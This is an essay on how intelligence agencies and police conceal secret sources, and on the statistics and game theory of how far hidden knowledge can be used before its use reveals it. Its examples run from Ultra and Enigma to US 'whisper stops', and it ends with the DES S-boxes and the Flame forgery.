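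Sometimes a target needed no special cover. When Allied aircraft were bombing villages behind the German lines every day, staff could add the village where Ultra had located a division to the next day's list.

Early in the war the British had disguised high-grade decrypts as reports from secret agents, which caused trouble among their own officials. According to Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker whom USCIB consulted, officials who knew the secret used the reports properly. Others guessed it, and because nobody had briefed them, nobody could control how they used it. Unimaginative officials, reasonably doubting the stated source, threw away the best intelligence of the war as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels."

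In 1944 and 1945, the French First Army fought under an American army group whose staff received Ultra but could not share it with the French. When something was urgent, the Americans would "concoct an approximately correct story" out of agents' reports. The Americans estimated that the German force opposite was about a quarter the size of the French army, while the French believed it was four times as large. The French protested for about six months before they began to trust the American figures.

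### The supply ships of June 1941

The Allies could also protect Ultra by leaving some targets alone. The usual example is from June 1941, when the Royal Navy was hunting German supply ships in the Atlantic. As the story goes, the Admiralty knew the ships' positions from decrypts but decided to spare two, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, because losing every ship at once would have made the Germans suspicious. British warships then came across both by chance, and the Germans lost them anyway.

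The losses are well documented. According to the chronology site Back to Normandy, a British armed merchant cruiser and aircraft from the carrier *Victorious* spotted the *Gonzenheim* near the Azores on 4 June, and her crew scuttled her as a battleship and a cruiser approached. HMS *Marsdale* captured the *Gedania* in the same waters. The crew of a third ship, the tanker *Esso Hamburg*, scuttled her the same day. A British interrogation report on the U-boat Archive site lists the *Gonzenheim* and the *Gedania*, the two ships supposedly spared, among seven supply ships the Germans had recently lost.

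The decision to spare two of them is harder to confirm. Back to Normandy credits Ultra with the discovery of the *Gonzenheim*, which would contradict the story for that ship. But chronologies can get such credits wrong, and warships sent after one target because of a decrypt could easily have come across another by chance. The story is plausible and fits British policy, but the sinkings alone do not prove it.

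If the account is true, the British left two ships alone and gained nothing by it. The Admiralty could limit the attacks it ordered but not chance encounters, and the Germans could not tell one from the other when they counted their losses. Working out how many targets a side can attack using decoded messages before the total gives the source away is a statistical problem.

### The Coventry legend

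According to a popular legend, Churchill knew from Ultra that German bombers would attack Coventry on the night of 14 November 1940, and he let the city burn to protect the secret. The raid killed 507 civilians, according to Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer.

The story goes back to F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* (1974), which revealed Ultra to the public. Winterbotham, a former air force officer, wrote the book entirely from memory, according to the International Churchill Society (2009). He remembered that the name Coventry appeared in a decrypt at three o'clock that afternoon, and that he telephoned it to one of Churchill's secretaries.

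The evidence is against him. The British knew from decrypts that a large raid called Moonlight Sonata was coming, but not where, and an Air Intelligence report on 12 November named London and parts of south-east England as possible targets, according to Historic Mysteries. A captured pilot had mentioned a raid on Coventry and Birmingham between 15 and 20 November, but a senior intelligence officer was sure the target was London. Churchill was driving to the country on the afternoon of the raid when he opened a despatch that predicted an attack on London, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). He turned back to the capital, which would have been strange if he knew the bombers were going elsewhere. In a London lecture, *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, Hinsley (1992) found no substance in claims that Ultra had been valuable during the Blitz.

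The supposed motive, protecting Ultra, is also weak. The bombers followed radio beams, which British aircraft could detect by flying through them. Historic Coventry points out that the Germans knew this, so jamming the beams would not have exposed Ultra. The British could therefore have defended Coventry without revealing their source, but they did not know it was the target.

The Coventry legend has lasted partly because it resembles the real policy. The British did pass up chances to use what they knew, though not at Coventry. Leaders of American intelligence have repeated the legend, according to The Week's *History detective*.

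### Admiral Yamamoto

On 14 April 1943 the Americans intercepted a message with the travel plans of Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, commander of the Japanese Combined Fleet and architect of the attack on Pearl Harbor. He would fly from Rabaul to the Bougainville area on 18 April, in one of two bombers escorted by six fighters. He would be just within range of American fighters on Guadalcanal, but if they attacked, the Japanese might ask how the pilots had known where to find him.

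Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, and his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, discussed whether to shoot down Admiral Yamamoto's plane. According to Cox (2018) in *H-018-2*, an official US Navy history, Layton had met Yamamoto and advised that no other Japanese admiral matched his stature, originality or charisma, so his death would do lasting damage. Nimitz knew the Japanese might change their code but decided the risk was worth taking, according to HistoryNet. Some accounts give President Roosevelt or Navy Secretary Frank Knox a part in the decision. Station HYPO's *Admiral Yamomoto Shoot Down Memo from Adm Wenger* (2026) notes that no official record of a presidential order exists and that Knox essentially left the decision to Nimitz.

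The cover story, that Australian coastwatchers near Rabaul had supplied the information, was rather weak. To avoid detection, the fighters took a roundabout route of about 600 miles, roughly twice the length of Yamamoto's flight, so they must have taken off before a coastwatcher could have seen his aircraft leave. A coastwatcher could have heard about the visit beforehand, but he would hardly have known the timetable.

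The fighters shot down both bombers and killed Yamamoto. The pilots soon worked out that the information came from intercepted messages, and some of them talked about it. This made the Navy so angry that it downgraded the mission commander's recommended Medal of Honor to a Navy Cross.

The staff officer who sent out the itinerary distrusted the Japanese army's communications and had forbidden anyone to send it through them, but then found that someone had. An investigator who learned this could blame the army for the leak without questioning the navy's cipher.

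### Why the Germans kept using Enigma

The Germans investigated Enigma's security more than once, but Hinsley thought they "never really did tumble to the idea" that it had been broken. In his account of one inquiry about the Atlantic, officers asked whether the machine might be unsafe, the cipher specialists said it could not be, and somebody blamed radar. The Germans also dismissed a warning from the Italians.

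*Der Fall Wicher*, an NSA study, describes growing German suspicion that the Allies were reading Enigma. In 1943 the Germans obtained further evidence that Polish codebreakers had read Enigma before the war, and a spy in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading U-boat messages. The Germans studied the machine's security and made many changes to it and to how they used it. By 1944 they spoke and acted as if they knew the Allies were reading Enigma, and they forbade users to send secret information or operational orders over it. But they blamed betrayal or captured keys (lists of the machine's settings). They never lost confidence in their teleprinter cipher, which the British called Tunny and were also reading.

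Captured keys were a tempting explanation for almost any suspicious loss, because the Germans could respond by simply issuing new ones. They used Enigma in huge numbers and accepted that machines and keys would sometimes fall into enemy hands, as Chris Intel Corner (2014), a researcher's blog, explains. The enemy could then read messages until the settings changed. If the Allies could break the machine itself, the Germans would have had to replace it throughout their forces in the middle of a war. The German cipher specialists also had reason to be confident in Enigma. Hinsley thought they were nearly right, since it would have been practically secure without Bletchley's new machines and some captured material.

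Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, was never fully convinced that their ciphers were secure. In April 1943 German codebreakers read an Allied report that placed five U-boats in an area where none had used its radio for several days. Direction finding could not explain this, because it works only on boats that transmit. Dönitz found it "disquieting," according to Weapons and Warfare. A few days later, partly for other reasons, he replaced the officer who had been reassuring him about the ciphers.

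German suspicions could hurt the Allies even when they were wrong about the cause. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted a version of Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages until December. The Independent attributes the change to Dönitz's worries about security.

German cipher agencies disagreed about how safe Enigma was. As of 2014 historians had not studied the agencies' security files in detail, so nobody can yet say exactly why the doubters lost. The British also kept using an unsafe cipher, for Allied convoys. Bletchley knew by August 1942 that the Germans had broken it, but the Admiralty did not replace it until the following June, and thousands of people died at sea as a result, according to The Independent.

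The Germans had some advantages over a defendant who knows only about his own traffic stop. Their staff had a list of every ship lost and every ship that got through, and Dönitz could have demanded a new cipher on suspicion alone. But they could not question witnesses under oath. They could question only captured airmen, some of whom had instructions to tell them about the radar.

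## How much a secret can be used before its use reveals it

A German officer with a list of sunk supply ships had to decide whether the British were good at finding ships or were reading his messages. An auditor reviewing a police officer's search records must similarly decide whether the results came from ordinary skill or hidden knowledge. Each success or failure is a small piece of evidence, and its strength depends on how much more likely that result is under one explanation than the other.

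### Evidence from a run of searches

In a hypothetical example, officers who rely on ordinary judgement find drugs in 5 percent of the cars they search, and officers who act on secret tips find them in 50 percent. The likelihood ratio of a search result is its probability if the officer is acting on tips, divided by its probability if he is relying on ordinary judgement. The ratio is 0.50/0.05, or 10, for a search that finds drugs, and 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, for one that doesn't. So each find multiplies the odds that the officer is acting on tips by ten, and each failure roughly halves them.

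If the searches are independent, the auditor can multiply the ratios. Four finds in eight searches give 10⁴ × 0.53⁴, or roughly 770 to 1. Whether that should convince him depends on what he believed beforehand. If he thinks one officer in 10,000 gets secret tips, even evidence of 1,000 to 1 leaves only about one chance in 11 that this officer gets them.

To predict how fast such evidence builds up, statisticians use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per observation:

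D = Σ P₁(x) × ln [P₁(x) / P₀(x)]

Here x ranges over the possible results, P₁(x) is the probability of a result with hidden knowledge, and P₀(x) is its probability without. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the logarithm of the evidence from n independent searches is n × D on average. For an officer who uses hidden knowledge in every search, D is 0.5 × ln 10 + 0.5 × ln 0.53, or about 0.83. Evidence of 1,000 to 1 corresponds to ln 1,000, about 6.9, so his results will typically reveal that knowledge after about eight searches.

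The officer can avoid detection for much longer by mixing guided searches with ordinary ones. If one search in ten is guided, his overall hit rate is 9.5 percent. A find then multiplies the odds by only 1.9, a failure multiplies them by 0.95, and D falls to about 0.017. The auditor now needs about 400 searches to reach 1,000 to 1. Those searches will have produced about 38 finds, compared with the 20 expected from ordinary skill. By then the officer has made 40 guided searches instead of eight, but he has also had to make 360 ordinary ones.

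### Why safe uses grow with the square root

Cutting the guided share to a tenth made the evidence in each search almost 50 times weaker. When only a small share f of searches is guided, the officer has fewer extra finds, and each find is less suspicious because his overall hit rate is closer to the ordinary one. The number of extra finds and the suspicion each one raises are both roughly proportional to f, so the evidence per search is roughly proportional to f². With these hit rates, it is about 2.1 × f² when f is small.

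Over N searches the total is therefore about 2.1 × f² × N. Suppose the officer wants to keep that total below some fixed limit B. He must hold f below √(B / 2.1N), and the number of guided searches, f × N, below √(B × N / 2.1). That number grows only with the square root of N. If he wants the evidence to average no more than 3 to 1 (so that B is ln 3, about 1.1), he can afford the following:

| Total searches | Guided searches | Share guided |
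|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 8 | 8% |
| 10,000 | about 72 | 0.7% |
| 1,000,000 | about 720 | 0.07% |

A hundred times as many occasions to use a secret allow only ten times as many safe uses. If an observer knows the ordinary hit rate and keeps counting, using the secret on any constant share of occasions, however small, will eventually reveal it.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a law of this form for hidden radio messages. Alice wants to send Bob a message while Willie, a warden, listens to the channel and tries to tell whether she is transmitting or there is only noise. Willie can err by raising a false alarm or by missing a transmission. If the probabilities of these two errors add up to 1, he is doing no better than guessing, so Alice tries to keep their sum close to 1.

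The proof follows the same steps as the search example. The divergence between noise alone and noise plus a weak signal grows with the square of the signal's power, and it adds up over n uses of the channel. Alice must therefore reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n, which lets her send a number of bits proportional to √n. If she tries to send more, then as n grows either Willie detects her almost surely or Bob cannot reliably read the message. She can also keep her power fixed and transmit in about √n of the n time slots, chosen at random, as the officer does with his guided searches. Bash and colleagues also considered a warden who already has a view on how likely Alice is to transmit. That knowledge helps him, but the number of bits she can send is still proportional to √n.

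The law holds only if the noise can produce whatever the signal produces. If ordinary officers never found drugs in a sealed fuel tank, a single find there would have an infinite likelihood ratio, and the number of safe uses would be zero. Admiral Dönitz was in a similar position when he read the Allied report that located U-boats keeping radio silence.

### An opponent who acts on what he learns

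Unlike the auditor, who only watches, a wartime enemy changes his behaviour as he learns, so the secret can lose its value long before he is sure of it. The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, two players with opposed interests meet repeatedly. One knows which of several possible games they are playing, and the other can learn it only from the first player's moves.

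*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) gives a two-state example that works like a burglary. One of two warehouses, north or south with equal probability, receives new valuables every day. A thief knows which one, but the guard does not. Each night the thief enters one warehouse and the guard watches one. The thief gains 1 if he enters the warehouse with the valuables while the guard is at the other, and 0 otherwise. In the morning the guard learns where the thief went, but not what he took.

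If the thief goes to the full warehouse, he can expect 1/2 on the first night, since the guard has to guess. But the guard then knows where the valuables are and stands there every night, so the thief earns nothing more. If the thief instead ignores what he knows and tosses a coin each night, he picks the full warehouse half the time and avoids the guard half the time. He then averages 1/4 a night for as long as the game lasts, and no strategy does better in the long run.

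An uninformed thief could also earn 1/4 a night by tossing a coin, so in a long game the secret is worth almost nothing to the thief, although he never loses it. It regains its value on the last night, when it no longer matters what the guard learns. Over two nights, his best plan is to toss a coin on the first night and go to the full warehouse on the second, for a total of 3/4.

### When partial use is best

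Aumann and Maschler's result covers every game of this kind. Let p be the probability that the uninformed player assigns to one of two states, and let u(p) be what the informed player can earn per round at that belief if he never uses his knowledge. For the thief, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p is 1/2.

The informed player can use his knowledge to move the other's belief, p, but the average belief must stay where it began, so if his behaviour sometimes raises p, it must at other times lower it. If he moves p to p′ or p″ and then reveals nothing more, his average earnings lie on the straight line between u(p′) and u(p″), at the point above the original p. The most he can earn on average in the long run is the highest point that any such line reaches above p. Plotted for every p, these highest points form the concave envelope of u, the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u.

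The shape of u therefore determines how much to reveal. The thief's curve is an arch, so a line between any two of its points runs below it, and he should hide everything. If the curve sags in the middle, as u(p) = −p(1 − p) does, a line from end to end runs above it, and he should use his knowledge fully. If the curve has a peak on either side of a dip, he should use his knowledge partially.

Renault gives an example of such a dip. In state A, the uninformed player loses 4 if he takes his first option and nothing if he takes his second. In state B, these losses are reversed. His third option loses him 2 if the informed player's move fits the true state and gains him 2 if it does not. When the states are equally likely, the informed player earns nothing in the long run by using his knowledge fully or by not using it at all. He can do better by choosing at the start the move that fits the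 state with probability 3/4, or the wrong move with probability 1/4, and repeating that choice forever. The other player then becomes 75 percent sure of the state. If he bets on the likelier state, he has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and loses an average of 1 a round. He loses the same average amount with the third option. The informed player therefore earns an average of 1 a round because he is willing to act against his own knowledge with probability 1/4.

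In a game of limited length, the informed player can do slightly better than the envelope. According to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015), the total extra gain over N rounds is at most a constant times √N. The square root appears for much the same reason as in the search example. The squared changes in the other player's belief can add up to only a fixed amount, so over a long game the informed player must keep the changes small on average. Renault's version of the bound limits the thief to at most 0.35 a night over 100 nights, compared with 0.25 for tossing a coin.

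Aumann and Maschler assumed that the secret stays the same. In *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan (2019) let the secret change at random during play, as if the owner sometimes moved the valuables, so what the guard has learned goes out of date. In some of these games, the informed player does best to alternate between phases of hiding and revealing, whereas with a fixed secret he can do all his revealing at the start. In the thief's game, he should still hide everything.

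People find this advice hard to follow. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had students in Strasbourg play these games for money, with payoffs ten times as large. In the version that matches the burglary, an informed player should choose the move that fits the state only about half the time until the last round. In three-round games, students chose it 79 percent of the time in the first round and 87 percent in the second. They were more careful in longer games, choosing it 58 percent of the time in the first of five rounds. When using the knowledge was the right choice, they almost always used it.

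The leak hurt them less than one might expect. In five-round games the informed players averaged 2.65 a round, compared with 3.07 for perfect play and 2.5 for perfect play without the knowledge. Their opponents did not exploit everything they could have learned. But the games lasted at most five rounds, and the players had only a few euros to gain, so restraint was presumably easier for them than for a commander who sees a convoy he could sink.

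### Saving a secret for high stakes

In the burglary, every night is worth the same. In wars and rivalries, some occasions matter more than others, so someone with a secret may want to save it for an important one. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, treated cracked codes, spies and double agents as resources that their owner risks losing by using them. In one of his dice games, where the roll sets the stakes and waiting costs money, the best rule is to act on a three or higher, which earns $8.25 on average. Acting on every roll earns $7, and waiting for a six loses $3.

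Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways into an enemy's computers. They described each such resource by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone, and stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if he uses it. The owner picks a threshold and acts whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the resource is then

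V = qG / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)]

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is a discount for delay, set at 0.9.

Suppose the yearly stakes are the roll of a die and each use halves the resource's chance of survival. If persistence is only 0.1, the owner should act at once, whatever the stakes, because the resource will probably be gone next year. If persistence is 1, he should wait for a four or higher, which makes the resource worth 7.7, compared with 6.4 if he acts every year. Rare but enormous stakes justify more patience. If the six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead, by the same formula he should wait for one of the top two.

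Axelrod and Iliev thought China acted too early in 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports and could probably have kept that power for years. Japan released the captain within three days, but it and other countries then invested in mines elsewhere, so the threat would not work as well again. Axelrod and Iliev admit that second-guessing a government is risky, and their model's parameters are hard to estimate even for the owner of a secret. Their advice to the other side, that a quiet period is poor evidence of safety because a rival may be holding something back for a crisis, is sounder than any verdict on a particular case.

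The timing models treat the risk of each use as fixed. The search example suggests that the risk depends on the record so far and on how many ordinary actions surround the use. An officer's tenth guided search in a month is more likely to reveal the secret than the first, but the risk is lower if the officer also makes many ordinary searches.

### What a cover story changes

The likelihood ratio compares hidden knowledge with the best innocent explanation available, and a cover story improves that explanation. Suppose the officer persuades the auditor that his dog is exceptional and that a team with such a dog would find drugs in 30 percent of its searches. If every search is guided and he finds drugs in half of them, the evidence per search drops from 0.83 to about 0.09, and the auditor needs about 80 searches instead of eight. The British benefited similarly from the story of their miraculous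 radar.

A second method, controlling what the observer sees, can allow more use of the secret than this. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) restates Aumann and Maschler's theorem for a player who sees only signals of the other player's moves. A strategy then counts as non-revealing if the signals would look the same in every state, even if the moves differ.

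Under that paper's definition, the thief could go to the full warehouse every night if the guard never learned which building he had entered. A whisper stop comes close to meeting that condition in court, where the police report reads much the same with or without a tip.

In the timing models, a cover story raises stealth, which lowers the stakes at which using the secret makes sense. In Axelrod and Iliev's dice example, with persistence at 0.8, the owner should wait for a three or higher if stealth is 0.1 but act every year if it is 0.8. This effect may help explain why Baltimore police used secret cell-site simulators for phone thefts, while the wartime rules forbade risking Ultra for a momentary advantage.

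But a cover story also gives the observer something new to check. If the auditor tests the dog and finds it ordinary, he can go back to an innocent hit rate of 5 percent and apply it to every search already in the file.

### Where the models fail

The auditor in the example knows that ordinary officers find drugs in exactly 5 percent of searches. A real auditor might know only that honest officers range from 3 to 12 percent, depending on their skill and the roads they patrol. A rate of 9.5 percent then proves nothing, because counting more searches would measure the rate more precisely without showing what caused it. The square root limit no longer applies, and the officer can use tips to guide one search in ten indefinitely. He is more likely to be caught if he starts receiving tips mid-career, because the auditor can compare his new rate with his earlier one. Tests for computer help in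 chess likewise depend on a good estimate of how well a player would do unaided.

Watching many people at once makes accusations less reliable. If an auditor checks 10,000 honest officers and flags everyone whose record gives evidence of 1,000 to 1, he may flag as many as ten by chance. He could require a million to one instead, but would then need twice as many searches from each officer.

Pooling officers' records makes tips easier to detect. Suppose an agency spreads its tips over 100 officers, each of whom makes 40 searches, four of them guided by tips. A typical officer's record gives odds of only about 2 to 1 that somebody is supplying tips, but the 4,000 searches together give odds of more than a billion billion to one. The pooled records still do not show which officers receive the tips. Spreading tips therefore hides them fairly well from judges, who see one case at a time, but much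 less well from anyone with the combined records.

All of this assumes that the observer runs the test. In *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players*, the opponent must give something up to find out what the informed player did.

In this model, a short-lived opponent never finds checking worthwhile, so the informed player can use his knowledge without revealing it. A patient opponent who stays in the game may check occasionally, at random, and the informed player then loses that freedom. A defendant with one traffic stop to explain is much like the short-lived opponent, since he would bear the whole burden of an inquiry that would mostly benefit later defendants.

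An observer may also detect a secret and tolerate it. In a formal model of counter-intelligence by Johnson (2024), governments act against foreign spies only when the spying exceeds a tacitly agreed level, and spies hold back to make discovery less likely. In that case, the other side's tolerance limits how much the secret can be used, and the spies can exceed that limit well before or well after the evidence reaches 1,000 to 1.

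## How a hidden source comes to light

Counting an officer's successes can expose a hidden source, but few outsiders have the records to do it. Most known cases came to light because someone wrote the secret down, mentioned it carelessly or boasted about it, or because a lawyer or judge kept asking until someone had to answer. A few came to light through what people made using the secret knowledge, such as a cipher that could withstand an attack nobody had published.

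### Documents and insiders

An agency that wants thousands of officers to hide a source has to tell them how, usually in writing. The 2013 Reuters report centred on the DEA's written instructions, and the agency later released its training papers to a journalist who requested them.

Documents can also leak from outside the government. WikiLeaks published emails from Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Texas, and among them Human Rights Watch found bulletins in which the senders asked police to look out for vehicles that might be carrying drugs. In several, they told officers to "develop your own probable cause for conducting a traffic stop." The researchers could not tell whether any particular bulletin was based on intelligence, but the senders evidently did not plan to reveal their source in court.

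Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. They mostly described surveillance programs rather than prosecutions. A defendant could therefore seldom use them to prove that his own case had begun with an intercept, but they gave defence lawyers a reason to ask whether it had.

Information requests are slow, and agencies resist them. Human Rights Watch sent requests to 22 federal agencies in January 2017 and was still waiting for final answers from many of them a year later. When Associated Press reporters asked local governments in Arizona and Texas about the Border Patrol's plate readers, its parent agency told those governments to withhold records, according to Tau and Burke. But one Texas county gave the reporters more than 70 pages of messages from Northwest Highway, the WhatsApp group where agents and deputies exchanged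 tips. The Border Patrol needs local police to make its stops, and each force that helps keeps its own records and has a duty to answer requests for them.

### Slips

In *United States v. Sheridan*, a federal case in New Mexico, an officer told a dispatcher that he was making a "whisper stop from DEA," without knowing that a machine was recording him. He could have left the DEA out of his report, but the defence had the recording.

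Cameras can also reveal a hidden source. Grobstein's lawyers used security video from the Albuquerque bus station as the basis for their claim that a DEA agent had secretly searched luggage, so they didn't have to rely on their client's word alone.

Another slip came from a prosecutor's choice of words. In *United States v. Sedaghaty*, an Oregon case about fraud and customs violations, the government wanted a judge to order a bank to hand over records held abroad. The bank and the defence suggested that some American agency might already have them. The prosecutor replied that the government would not have gone to this trouble "if we had records that we could use in court." Steven Wax, the defence lawyer, immediately told the judge that the government could still have the records in a form it couldn't use. Later proceedings dealt with classified information, though Human Rights Watch could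 not learn what it was.

The slip with the largest known consequence helped a man named Wakil, whom an Arizona state court had convicted after a traffic stop. The stated reason for the stop was something improperly attached to his windscreen. After his conviction, records from a federal case in California revealed that the DEA had requested the stop. The government had been tracking his rental car with a device it had installed without a warrant. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that attaching such a device to a car and using it to track the car is a search.

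The Arizona prosecutors argued that the windscreen violation gave the police an independent basis for the stop. The judge rejected this and overturned the conviction in November 2014. The ruling fits the test from *Murray*, since without the tracker the police would hardly have been looking for a reason to stop Wakil. Someone had kept the DEA's request out of the Arizona file, but it was in the California one. Without the California case, Wakil would probably never have learned about the tracker.

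### Boasts by politicians

Intelligence agencies brief members of Congress in secret, and those members sometimes have to defend surveillance in public. In December 2012, the Senate was about to vote on renewing the law that includes Section 702. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, argued for renewal and listed recent terrorism arrests in a way that implied the surveillance had helped. Several of the defendants had received no notice of any such surveillance.

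One of them was Mohamed Osman Mohamud, whom a jury soon convicted of trying to bomb a Christmas tree lighting in Portland, Oregon. Prosecutors told him about the surveillance only when he was awaiting sentencing. This allowed him to challenge it, but he lost in a federal appeals court in 2016.

In January 2015 John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, said the government had used "the FISA program" to investigate Christopher Cornell, an Ohio man accused of plotting to attack the Capitol. FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Human Rights Watch thought Boehner probably meant Section 702 of the act, because he was arguing that Congress should renew the program. Three years later, the public court records still contained no sign that prosecutors had told Cornell about any surveillance under the act.

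The DEA's Special Operations Division avoided this problem by refusing credit for arrests. A surveillance program that Congress must renew can't easily do the same, because its supporters want to cite successes, and many of those are criminal cases. But a politician's remark is weak evidence that surveillance was used in any one defendant's case. A Senate lawyer later wrote that Feinstein had meant only that the threat of terrorism remained, not that the surveillance had played a part in the cases she listed. Mohamud received a notice that confirmed the suspicion in his case, but Cornell had only Boehner's remark as evidence.

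### Questions in court

The defence in *United States v. Collins*, a case about cyberattacks by Anonymous, had a Snowden document on British intelligence operations against the group. At a hearing in May 2014, public defender Todd Watson told the judge that anything further was presumably top secret, so the defence could get it only if the court ordered the agencies to look. Another defence lawyer, John Kiyonaga, pointed out that every relevant agency had offices that dealt only with other agencies.

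When Judge Liam O'Grady asked the prosecutors why they could not simply put the question to the NSA, they offered to find out whether anyone from the intelligence agencies had been undercover in certain chat channels or involved with the intended victims. That question was so narrow that an agency that had intercepted the chats without joining them could truthfully have answered no. In September the prosecutors were still opposing a motion to enforce a discovery order, arguing that the defendant had not shown that the information existed. By October plea bargains had ended most of the case.

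Questioning a police officer can be more effective, because he has to answer under oath. A state trooper in a Georgia case agreed on the witness stand that he had been pretending when he made a whisper stop, and that he had known exactly what he was looking for. He said he had done it to protect an informant. A former federal prosecutor advised defence lawyers who doubt the reason for a stop to ask the officer why he was there and who had sent him.

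The government also gives up some secrets voluntarily. Human Rights Watch found dozens of published court opinions about whisper stops, and in many of them the government had admitted that another agency asked for the stop. It is unclear how prosecutors decide when to admit this. Presumably they are more willing once the police have arrested the rest of a drug ring, or when the officer needs the other agency's knowledge to justify what he did.

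### Alek Schott's dashcam

Alek Schott, the Houston man whose car Deputy Joel Babb searched, was never charged, so no prosecutor had to disclose anything to him. He sued the deputies and learned through the lawsuit why they had stopped him.

Schott's lawyers at the Institute for Justice describe the stop in *Texas Sheriff’s Deputy Falsifies Traffic Offense to Justify Unwarranted Truck Search*. On 16 March 2022 Schott was driving home from a work trip when Babb pulled him over south of San Antonio, saying he had drifted over the line at the edge of the road. Babb put him in the passenger seat of the patrol car, promised him a warning and questioned him about drugs and cash. Schott refused to allow a search. Babb called for a dog, which jumped up at the truck a split second after its handler gestured upwards. Three officers then searched the truck for nearly 40 minutes and found nothing.

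Schott's dashcam footage shows him staying in his lane. When he complained, the sheriff's office told him to file a lawsuit if he was unhappy, according to Charles (2026) in *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme*. He sued in June 2023.

Babb had deleted the Northwest Highway chat from his phone, but Schott's lawyers recovered some of the messages and questioned Babb under oath. They learned that Border Patrol agents had asked for the stop. The agents knew that Schott had driven to Carrizo Springs, about 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight in a hotel and met a female colleague there in the morning. Babb testified that the tip came from a man he knew only as "Kiki," who he believed worked at an intelligence-sharing centre in Laredo. Christie Hebert, one of the lawyers, told Tau and Burke that they had taken the case as a clear example of an unconstitutional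 stop and had found "something much larger."

On 28 September 2026, after about three hours, a federal jury found Bexar County liable and awarded Schott $76, apparently a dollar for each minute of the stop. Putman (2026) reported in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* that the jury based its verdict on evidence that the violation never happened and that a county policy or custom had led to the stop.

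A stop can still be legal if police lie about seeing a traffic violation. In *United States v. Magallon-Lopez* (2016), officers falsely told a driver they had seen him commit one, and a federal appeals court upheld the stop because investigators already had good grounds to suspect him of carrying drugs. Judge Marsha Berzon agreed with the result but was troubled that the law allowed police to lie like this. The tip that Schott had taken a short trip and spent a night in a hotel was a much weaker reason for a stop, so the county needed the traffic violation to be real. If Deputy Babb had followed Schott until he actually drifted over the line, the dashcam would have confirmed Babb's account.

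### A cipher that was too strong

A product's design can reveal what its makers knew. In the 1970s the US government wanted a standard cipher for civilian use, and IBM designed one with advice from the NSA. The government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in full and adopted it in 1977. But IBM and the NSA would not explain how the designers had chosen its eight S-boxes, the tables that scramble the message by turning each group of six bits into four. Martin Hellman and colleagues at Stanford examined the tables in 1976, found regularities that looked deliberate, and worried that the designers had built in a weakness the NSA could exploit.

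In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to attack ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the victim to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in the same chosen bits. The cipher DES mixes in its key by flipping the same bits in both messages, which leaves the difference between them unchanged whatever the key is. Only the S-boxes change the difference unpredictably, and they produce some differences more often than others.

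For a given input difference, an S-box has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so each output difference should come from two pairs on average, but some come from many more. The attacker uses these likely outcomes to predict how a difference will pass through the cipher's 16 rounds. When a pair of messages behaves as he predicted, he learns something about the key.

Against DES, his best pattern spans two rounds and involves three S-boxes, which do what he wants with probability

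14/64 × 8/64 × 10/64 ≈ 1/234

The attacker needs this to happen six times in a row, which happens for about one pair in 160 trillion. Biham and Shamir's attack on the full cipher therefore needs about 140 trillion chosen messages, far too many to be practical.

They also tried the attack on altered versions of DES. With random S-boxes, about two million messages were enough. Even reordering the original S-boxes could cut the number to about 275 billion. IBM had picked S-boxes that were remarkably good at resisting an attack that supposedly nobody knew about at the time.

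An observer in 1990 could reason about DES as an auditor reasons about a police officer's searches. Its strength against differential cryptanalysis was very unlikely to be chance and quite likely if the designers had known the attack. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team had known about it by 1974. One of their design rules was that no more than eight of the 32 input pairs with a given difference could produce the same output difference. Coppersmith wrote that IBM kept the rules secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and ended the United States' lead over other countries in cryptography.

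In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs about 9 trillion messages and does not require the attacker to choose them. The S-boxes do not make DES especially strong against this attack, so the IBM team had probably not thought of it.

The S-boxes were public for about 15 years before academic researchers understood them. Hellman's group saw in 1976 that the designers had chosen them deliberately, but it didn't know about the attack they were meant to resist, so it suspected a trapdoor when the designers had in fact made the cipher stronger.

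### The forged signature in Flame

In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had found Flame, spying software that had infected computers in the Middle East, mostly in Iran. It could spread by posing as an update from Microsoft because its makers had forged the digital signature that Windows requires before accepting one.

Software companies sign a short fingerprint of a file, called a hash, instead of the whole file. One of Microsoft's licensing systems still used an old hash function, MD5, which reduces a file of any length to 128 bits. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, and Microsoft's system automatically signed the harmless one. Because the hashes matched, the signature was also valid for the other certificate, which let Flame's makers sign software that Windows would accept as Microsoft's.

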